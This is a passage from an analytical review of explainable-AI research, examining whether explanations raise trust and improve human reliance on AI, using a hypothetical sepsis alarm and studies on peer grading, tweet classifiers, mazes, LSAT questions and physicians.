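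If the two findings are independent within each group, the doctor can add the weights. The total of about 0.7 means the findings together multiply the odds of sepsis by 1.67. If 2% of patients on the ward develop sepsis, this patient's risk is about 3.3%. The doctor could not have learned from the weights alone that sepsis was still unlikely, so a display that left out the starting risk could mislead her.

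In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who received such evidence made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than people who received recommendations, though they also ignored good advice slightly more often. Miller thinks recommendations may still be best when an organisation has to make a very large number of decisions. The proposal also fits the sepsis alarm poorly, because the alarm is meant to bring someone to a patient whom nobody is worried about. Evidence for and against sepsis would be useful after the doctor arrives, but it can't replace the alarm.

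### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort. If a program gives 89 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the program found it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people who use AI advice to make decisions only to the extent that they make this kind of check possible. They use this idea to explain why adding explanations so often fails to make a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone. They argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

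On the ward, a language model might flag a patient as allergic to penicillin and cite the line in her notes that records the allergy, which the nurse can read. But if the sepsis model predicts that a patient will become ill within six hours, no list of weights will let the nurse confirm the prediction at the time. She can confirm that the patient's lactate is high, but most patients with high lactate may never develop sepsis.

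This account also explains why a checking aid need not be faithful to the model. The line in the notes is good evidence of an allergy even if the language model produced its warning for some other reason.

However, the thesis seems slightly too strong. In Ferrario and Loi's example, the dermatologist learns that an AI relied on pixels far from the lesion. This shows him that the AI's diagnosis is no reason to abandon his own, even though it neither verifies the AI's diagnosis nor proves it wrong, since a badly supported diagnosis can be correct by luck. Similarly, a nurse who learns that an alarm reflects the culture order can give the alarm less weight, though she still doesn't know whether the patient has sepsis.

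### What doctors and patients prefer

If explanations are for their audience, it seems natural to ask the audience what it wants. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study of clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes or mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were.

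One possible reason is that the two groups have different questions. A physician has to decide what is wrong and how to treat it, while a patient may wonder whether things could have gone differently. But satisfaction does not show that people have understood a counterfactual. A patient could be pleased with a counterfactual about her heart rate and still mistake it for advice about treatment.

Other studies of clinicians suggest that they often want explanations for reasons besides trust. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 healthcare professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic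 bias above explainability as factors in their trust but still consistently asked for explanations.

A clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, would look at an explanation only if the risk rating didn't match their own impression of the patient. This fits the view that explanations are for checking, but it is a risky way to check because a clinician who makes the same mistake as the model won't look at the explanation.

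People's preferences can show which questions they have and which formats they find clear, but not whether an explanation is accurate or improves decisions. Some of the clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that matched their existing mental model, and one senior doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Clinicians who judge explanations this way might give a poor rating to one that exposed a fault in the model. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

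A survey also cannot settle what purpose explanations should serve. Even if every patient preferred a reassuring explanation to an accurate one, the hospital would still have reason to give the accurate one.

### Whether these are rivals to warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues could accept much of this view. They hold that warranted trust can come from understanding a model's reasoning or from observing its behaviour, so understanding and checking are often how people come to trust a model for good reasons, or to distrust it.

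But a successful check can also make trust unnecessary. Someone who checks the program's answer by multiplying 89 by 97 doesn't need to trust the program, even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging a person's reliance by its outcome and judging it by her strategy. A nurse who acts on a false alarm from a good model has relied on it wrongly, judged by the outcome, but her strategy may have been reasonable. Warranted trust can give her a good strategy, but she can find out that this alarm is false only by checking the particular patient.

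Understanding a model can also be useful when it gives nobody a reason to trust the model more or less. Suppose a hospital has tested a sepsis model thoroughly, and its nurses rely on it exactly as much as the results justify. Researchers then discover that the model depends partly on a slight rise in patients' breathing rate during sleep, which doctors had never studied. Further research confirms that the rise often occurs a day before the fever. Doctors now know an early sign of sepsis, and nurses on wards without the model can watch for it.

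A defender of the warranted-trust view could reply that the discovery does affect trust, because a model that uses a real sign of infection is more likely to work in other hospitals. That gives another hospital a good reason to trust the model more before testing it. But on the original ward, the test results already included the breathing rate's contribution, so the nurses should answer the model's alarms just as often as before.

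## Whether explanations raise trust

The first half of the adoption claim is that explanations raise people's trust in a system. Researchers can test this prediction about attitudes by giving explanations to only some people and comparing how much each group trusts the system. This is trust in the thin sense that psychologists study, but even that is hard to measure.

### Asking people and watching them

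Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) averaged the answers to one with 19 items. Some items concern the system's reliability and predictability, but others concern the person's general readiness to trust, familiarity with automation and attitude towards the engineers. An explanation of one output can hardly change how trusting someone is in general, so the average may understate a change in their view of the system.

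Researchers can instead measure trust by watching what people do. Papenmeier and colleagues also had participants judge a set of short texts alone, then again after seeing a classifier's answers. They counted switching from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one as a sign of trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues had people rate job applicants with a system's advice and measured how far their ratings were from the system's.

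The two kinds of measure can disagree because trust is only one cause of behaviour. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* points out that many programmers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway, and that time pressure also affects what people accept. Confidence in one's own judgement matters too. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two nurses could therefore give the sepsis model the same trust score but respond differently to its alarms, because one has twenty years' experience and is more confident in their own judgement.

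A single scale may also be the wrong way to measure trust. Visser and colleagues draw on research that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. A nurse might expect the sepsis model to catch most cases and also watch closely for the patients it tends to miss. On a scale from no trust to complete trust, she would probably choose the middle, as would a colleague with no opinion. Some evidence supports the distinction. In a 2004 study of websites offering expert advice, people's disposition to distrust was a better predictor of how risky they thought the sites were than their disposition to trust. But Visser and colleagues concede that few researchers have tested the idea.

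### A weak average with a wide spread

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results for 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 (0.194 elsewhere in the paper) between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This is weak on the paper's own scale, where correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 count as weak, although they describe it as moderate in the abstract.

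A weak correlation between explanations and trust can still matter. If half of 200 nurses get explanations, and half of the 200 say they trust the model, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that 60 of the nurses with explanations trust it, compared with 40 of those without. If explanations caused the difference, they would be useful to a hospital that wanted its nurses to use a good model.

The average hides a good deal of variation. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies and not chance. They also give the variance of the underlying correlations as 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within

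0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or roughly 0.01 to 0.38

The narrow confidence interval therefore describes only the average. A hospital that introduced explanations might see almost no association with trust, or one twice as strong as the average. This variation makes the meta-analysis easier to reconcile with *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, which reports that explanations do not consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it.

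A correlation also doesn't show that explanations produced the trust. People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more favourably, and people who like technology may rate both highly. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Cramer and colleagues of a system that recommended works of art. People who felt that they understood the system trusted it more, but there was no evidence that making the system more transparent directly affected their trust. Atf and Lewis do not report a separate figure for randomised experiments, which would have been better evidence about cause.

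Trust can also depend on who people think built a system. Atf and Lewis describe, as background, a project in Vienna by Cech and Wagner in which residents helped create a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, not a for-profit company, had built it.

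The meta-analysis also does not cover whether the systems deserved trust. The correlation rises equally whether an explanation leads people to trust a good model or a bad one. Because Atf and Lewis concentrate on AI that does not generate text or images, their average is a poor guide to how people judge a language model's written reasons.

### Why averages can mislead

An explanation can expose a wrong prediction as well as support a correct one. Visser and colleagues think that researchers who expect explanations to raise trust usually overlook this. Suppose explanations raise the nurses' trust by ten points when the reasons for an alarm are sound, and lower it by ten points when the main reason is that somebody ordered a blood culture. If the two cases are equally common, the average change is zero. A researcher would report that explanations had no effect on trust, even though they had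 raised and lowered it in the right cases, which is their purpose on the warranted-trust view.

Studies also differ in their participants and settings. Visser and colleagues list influences on trust that include expertise, personality, culture, the risk people see in the task and their trust in the organisations that develop or regulate AI. Researchers know a fair amount about which individual factors predict trust but have hardly explored how these factors interact. A feature attribution might reassure an engineer in a low-risk task and worry a doctor in a dangerous one, and averaging their responses would hide both effects.

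What people expected to hear is another such influence, and an early experiment showed how much it can matter.

### Explaining an unwelcome result

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied an online course in which students graded one another's essays and an algorithm then adjusted the grades. The idea came from a university class where some students had harsher graders than others. The instructor reassured them by promising a statistical correction, but they were upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

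In the online experiment, 103 learners received their final grade with one of three amounts of information, chosen at random. The first group read only that the grade came from their peers. The second group also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third group read the same explanation as the second, and also saw the original grades and how the algorithm had turned them into the final one. Learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could identify those whose final grade was more than two points below their own estimate. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was as follows.

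| | Grade only | Procedure explained | Procedure and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade well below own estimate** | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| **Grade about as expected or better** | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Across all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust. Among the disappointed learners, those who saw the explanation of the procedure had higher trust, but adding the original grades seemed to cancel the benefit. Kizilcec suggests that studies of transparency may have disagreed partly because few of them considered whether people got the result they expected.

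He offers two reasons why the extra information might have backfired. It may have confused people, since learners who saw the original grades rated their understanding lower than those who read only about the procedure. Or it may have drawn their attention back to a result they thought unfair. A third possibility is that some learners saw that their peers had disagreed widely about their essays, and so had good reason to trust the grade less. In an earlier online course, only 66% of the median peer grades were within 10% of the instructor's grade. The experiment cannot distinguish learners who had good reason for doubt from those who were merely annoyed, because it did not vary how accurate the grades were.

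The experiment was also small, and each number in the table is based on about 17 people on average. One of the four questions in the trust score was about how well people understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score by informing people, even if they were no more confident in the system.

A recent experiment on a similar problem had more than ten times as many participants. For *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025) recruited 1,107 delivery riders from a large food platform in China. According to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, the riders considered a case in which an AI system had fined a rider and given an explanation. The explanation varied in two ways. It either stated what had happened (for example, a delivery was three minutes late) or gave a counterfactual (for example, the rider would have avoided the fine by accepting only orders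 he could deliver on time). It was also either local, with details of the particular delivery, or global, with the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

Riders accepted the decision more readily when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. These benefits were smaller when the explanation was both counterfactual and local. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, because riders have to take in the details of their own case while imagining a different one. A follow-up with a simpler scenario gave similar results.

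Press accounts have made the finding sound more dramatic than the paper's abstract does. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026), for example, says that acceptance "drops" when riders get both kinds at once. According to the abstract, the combination reduces the positive effects, which could still leave acceptance higher than with a factual, global explanation. In an invented example, 50% of riders accept a fine with a factual, global explanation, 60% accept it if the explanation is only counterfactual or only local, and 55% accept it if the explanation is both. The combination is then worse than either alone but better than neither.

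The cause of the overload is also less clear than it seems. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, contrasts two messages to a rider called Alex. The bad one says that his rating fell because his latency rose by 15% relative to the global average and his acceptance rate deviated from the optimal algorithm. The good one tells him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds if he wants a better rating. But the good message covers both Alex and what he could do differently, while the bad one contains no counterfactual. The example suggests that length and jargon may cause much of the overload.

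Neither experiment asked people whether they would choose to use the system. A rider may accept a fine because he thinks the platform treated him fairly, or because he would lose an hour of work by arguing. Acceptance is also not always the right aim. If the restaurant had caused the delay, a good explanation would help the rider see that the fine was a mistake, and he should then be less willing to accept it.

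### When the system or the explanation is bad

On the warranted-trust view, whether trust falls when it should matters more than how much explanations raise it. Papenmeier and colleagues varied the quality of both the system and its explanations. They asked 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable answers, to imagine managing a company's social media account and to decide which of 15 tweets were offensive. Participants first judged the tweets without a classifier's help, then saw the same tweets with the answers of one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst classifier was a copy of the best one, trained on reversed labels.

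Some participants saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier. Others saw four random words highlighted, or none. To check that the first kind of highlight was faithful to the classifiers, the researchers gave them only the four highlighted words from each tweet. The classifiers gave their original answers at least 97% of the time with the faithful words, but only 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. Average scores on the trust questionnaire were as follows.

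| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| **76%** | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| **3%** | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

No explanation raised trust in any classifier. Trust depended mostly on accuracy, and even the faithful highlights did not lead people to trust a classifier that was nearly always wrong. But participants could notice errors unusually easily because they had just judged the same tweets themselves. A nurse cannot check a prediction about the next six hours this way, so the result is only weak evidence that she would notice a bad model.

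Bad explanations had a less consistent effect. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful ones left it unchanged, which is desirable on the warranted-trust view. With the 97% classifier, faithful and random highlights both lowered trust to 2.7. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do and are disappointed when it relies on statistical associations. If so, accurately explaining a good system reduced some of the trust it deserved.

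The same table allows a rough version of the test that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed, changing the model's quality and seeing how much trust changes. Trust was 0.4 lower for the 76% classifier than for the 97% one without explanations, but only 0.1 lower with faithful highlights. If anything, people with faithful highlights distinguished less well between a very good classifier and a mediocre one. The figures are rounded and the differences small, so this may be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations made trust more responsive to accuracy.

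People's behavior did not match the trust they reported. When their own answer was correct and the 97% accurate classifier's was wrong, participants switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights and 6% of the time with no explanation, although those with no explanation said they trusted the classifier more. The difference comes down to roughly ten people, because each group had about 30 people and such a good classifier gave each of them only one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues call for further validation of the measure. Still, these results suggest that an explanation can make people say they trust a system less and yet follow its mistakes more.

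The 3% classifier also shows a limit of trust scores. It always gave the opposite answer to the 97% classifier, so anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 97% of the time. Participants still rated it as much less predictable. They were right to distrust it, but they missed the pattern that would have made it useful.

Hunsicker and colleagues varied the quality of the outputs within a single session. They showed 218 people the CVs of six job applicants, with a system's suitability score for each. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also received explanations, which the researchers expected to make the wrong scores easier to spot.

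Participants trusted the system less and rated it as less competent when its scores were wrong. This is the right response, and it appears to have come from comparing the scores with the CVs. Explanations counteracted this by keeping people closer to the wrong scores, though they made little difference when the scores were accurate. Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make a wrong output more convincing instead of exposing the error. They also argue that trust fell because the wrong scores violated people's expectations, but they had initially registered a somewhat different account, so this one is less certain than the drop in trust itself.

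The wolf-and-husky experiment is the clearest case of an explanation lowering trust in a bad system, but it had no good classifier for comparison. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, which on its own could mean that such explanations make people warier of any classifier, as the faithful highlights did with the 97% one. The best evidence against this is that far more students mentioned the snow after seeing the explanations, so they seem to have distrusted the classifier for the right reason.

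It is harder to say whether trust falls when a bad explanation looks good. Random words look like nonsense, and Papenmeier and colleagues left explanations that seem sensible but misdescribe the model to later research. One example would be the textbook list of symptoms shown for an alarm that a blood culture order actually triggered, where nothing on the nurse's screen would lower her trust.

Some explanations are empty rather than false, such as saying that the alarm on the ward went off because the risk score was above the threshold. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and that a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a real one. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to intelligent systems in 2019, using explanations without content. Visser and colleagues list the 2019 study among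 those that investigate or observe how explanations can mislead people, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* also warns that people sometimes trust a system because of the mere illusion of an explanation.

Langer's team also found that the quality of the reason began to matter when complying had more serious consequences. They thought people were then paying attention rather than responding automatically. But a nurse on a sepsis ward who has already answered a dozen alarms in a shift may well respond to the next one out of habit, even though the stakes are high, and an empty reason could then reassure her as much as a real one.

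## Whether explanations improve reliance and decisions

The second half of the adoption claim is that explanations get people to use a system. But using the sepsis model helps a nurse only if she acts on its true alarms and not on its false ones. To find out whether explanations help her, researchers have to count how often she acts on each kind of alarm.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Over-reliance is following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calls reliance appropriate when a person accepts a correct output or corrects an incorrect one. Too much trust can cause over-reliance, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that people may also follow a system by mistake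 or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

Suppose a nurse makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. Because each decision has only two possible answers, she is right whenever she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the AI when it is right** | 76 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| **Follows the AI when it is wrong** | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
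| **Agrees with the AI** | 90 | 95 |
| **Decides correctly** | 76 + 6 = 82 | 78 + 3 = 81 |

Explanations raise her agreement with the AI from 90 to 95, which seems to support the adoption claim, but she makes one fewer correct decision overall because she gains two and loses three. Her under-reliance falls from 5% to 2.5%, while her over-reliance rises from 70% to 85%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is the share of its correct answers that she follows, and o is her over-reliance, then

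share of correct decisions = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

If the AI were right 95% of the time and the nurse's habits stayed the same, explanations would raise her accuracy from about 92% to 93%. But anything that made her agree with the AI more often could do the same, even an empty explanation. So when an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, a rise in their accuracy doesn't show that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

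A stricter standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In the example, the AI alone would be right 80 times. If the nurse alone would be right 75 times, she and the AI achieve complementary performance with or without explanations. If she alone would be right 85 times, she would do better without the AI.

### When people and the AI are equally good

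Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that most of the evidence for explanations came from studies in which the AI was much more accurate than the people. Explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87%.

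They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME, whose inventor Ribeiro was one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book.

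People and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on this, and people who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time.

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the nurse example. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves. These people may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and become more careful.

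The researchers also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but did not significantly raise their accuracy. On an LSAT question with four options, someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

These results show that a single number, the AI's confidence, can be as useful as highlighted words or a written argument. Every group with AI help saw that number, so the results do not rule out that explanations help people who see only the AI's answer.

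### Making people think first

Some designers try to reduce over-reliance by getting people to consider the evidence before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the condition, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

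The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its suggestions came with a list of the ingredients it had recognised and the estimated effect of each replacement, so a participant could notice if it had missed the rice, for example.

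When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI in the same cases. Forcing people to think first raised the 8% to 27% and cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But participants also had to choose a replacement, and over-reliance for the whole decision fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

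Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that thinking first also made people less willing to accept correct suggestions. Across all the questions, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, people found the main source of carbohydrate 57% of the time when they had to think first and 56% when they didn't.

The experiment had no group that received suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations caused the over-reliance. It does show that an explanation can contain the clue to a mistake and still not help most people. The gain from forcing suggests that inattention was part of the problem.

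### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people might not read explanations carefully because checking an AI takes effort, which they weigh against what they gain by getting the answer right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. For example, checking an argument about a passage of text takes about as long as reading the passage.

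Five studies, with 731 people in total, tested this using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. The explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route. If the AI had chosen the wrong exit, the line went through a wall.

In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance, because people could easily find the exit themselves. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either, although the researchers had expected one. But in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice of exit. Their overall accuracy was also higher in an exploratory analysis.

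The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to check. They gave some people the same route in words, as a long list of steps such as "left, left, up, right". These people over-relied more than those who saw the highlighted line, and no less than those who had no explanation. Over-reliance fell to zero in a version that turned the line blue after it crossed a wall, but only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

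This is the clearest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because users can check the AI's answer by seeing whether its route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Few explanations of a medical prediction could show so directly whether the prediction is right. For a feature attribution to flag a sepsis model's false alarms reliably, the hospital would have to know in advance which alarms were false, in which case it could silence them without the explanation.

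### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they usually did not achieve complementary performance, which means beating both people alone and AI alone, and on average they did worse than the better of those two (g = −0.23).

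Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Combining the two outperformed either alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in a study that used the same design for each. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation may do little to help someone who cannot recognise a good answer.

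Some explanations may have had an effect even though Vaccaro and colleagues found none on average. Averaging over mazes of every size, for example, would have hidden the benefit of explanations in the large ones. The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed used very different tasks and explanations, and there were too few to test whether explanations worked better with some kinds of AI than with others.

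In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report an update that covers 420 papers and only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents did most of the searching and reading, and the researchers checked samples of the work. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, though, people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

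This result is a reason to keep studying explanations, but it is weak evidence that they improve people's judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as exploratory. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without. Gains are measured against people working alone, so if the AI performs better than they do, an explanation can increase the gains just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

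### An explanation meant to give the error away

Hunsicker and colleagues expected their explanations to help people spot a system's wrong scores for job applicants, but the explanations kept people's judgments closer to those scores.

Each explanation was a bar chart of five features, including the applicant's final grade, work experience and English skills. When the system's score was too low, the bars were also too low. One chart showed English skills and the final grade as counting against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English and an above-average grade. The CV was on the same page as the chart, so a participant could have found the mistake by comparing them.

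Participants who saw the charts felt they understood the system better than those who did not (an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58). However, the charts did not make the wrong scores seem more unexpected. About 40% of participants had some experience as recruiters, and accounting for this did not change the main results.

Like the highlighted routes, the charts showed faulty steps behind a faulty output. But a route through a wall is obviously wrong, whereas deciding how much fluent English should add to a score for an insurance job takes some judgement. A participant who was unsure may have taken the low bar as information about the job rather than as a mistake.

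The distance between a participant's rating and the system's score measures partial reliance as well as full acceptance or rejection. This measure suits a task with no simple right answer, but the size of the errors is also harder to establish in such a task. The "true" scores came from the ratings of six graduate students.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent sentences, which people may find easier to follow and more persuasive than a bar chart. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argued that such explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without consistently making them more accurate. They later revised the paper and weakened one of its most striking claims.

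In the first experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing. The students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either from a language model or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. On the puzzles where they had originally disagreed with an AI that was wrong, the explanation did not change their accuracy.

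In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. The error recovery rate, the share of the AI's mistakes on which a student found the right answer, was 16.2% for students who saw the language model's explanations and 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. In the August 2026 revision, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the same difference is not statistically significant. The original claim rested on a test across all the groups, and its result was identical to the result for overall accuracy. Two different measures would almost never give identical results, so one of the results was probably an error.

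The gap between the groups is not negligible, with 13 correct answers out of 80 in one and 30 out of 80 in the other. But each group's 80 answers came from only 20 people, so a few good puzzle-solvers could account for much of the gap. Overall accuracy was similar, at 57.0% with explanations, 60.5% with probabilities and 53.5% with only the AI's answer. According to the revision, none of the additions significantly improved on the answer alone. The experiment is therefore compatible with the view that explanations hide errors, but does not establish it.

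The third experiment had a different result. Eighty students answered LSAT questions with an AI that was again right on six out of ten.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed correct answers | Recovered from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer only** | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| **Language model's explanation** | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| **Expert's explanation** | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
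| **Probabilities** | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. This doesn't prove complementary performance, because no group worked without AI help. But students who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, so it seems unlikely that many would have reached 72.5% unaided.

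Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are themselves written arguments, while readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The model's probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, because it often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Since the two tasks differed in several ways, the experiments cannot show which difference mattered. The participants were all university students in science and engineering, who may be better than most people at following an argument.

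The LSAT result also seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations did not help on similar questions. However, their explanations were at most two sentences long, and their comparison group saw the AI's confidence. A longer explanation may give readers more steps to check, or simply teach them how to solve the problem.

### Doctors with explanations

Doctors know more about their task than most participants in these experiments, which could make them better at using explanations, but the evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The prediction significantly improved their accuracy, but adding the map did not significantly improve it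 further.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also includes that study among three it associates with over-reliance or related biases. Both can be true, because people can over-rely more and still make more correct decisions.

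In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' initial answers let the researchers distinguish reliance on the model from mere agreement with it. Physicians adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time when they had first answered incorrectly, and resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time when they had first answered correctly.

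Supporting citations were associated with physicians following the model's advice much more often, whether or not it was correct. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right also gave up their correct answer for incorrect advice 65% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 8% when it didn't.

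The comparison is between different questions, so the wrong answers with citations may have been harder to recognise as wrong. Still, a citation should be one of the easier explanations to check, since physicians can read the source. The result suggests that many physicians either believed the advice because it cited a source, or read the source and thought it supported the wrong answer.

Doctors' existing views of AI matter too. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* compared four commonly studied factors: explainability, clinical expertise, clinicians' prior attitude to AI, and whether the AI's advice was correct. The last two had the most consistent effects. Only five of the studies it reviewed measured doctors' attitudes, individual decisions and final performance together, so it is often hard to say why an explanation did or didn't help.

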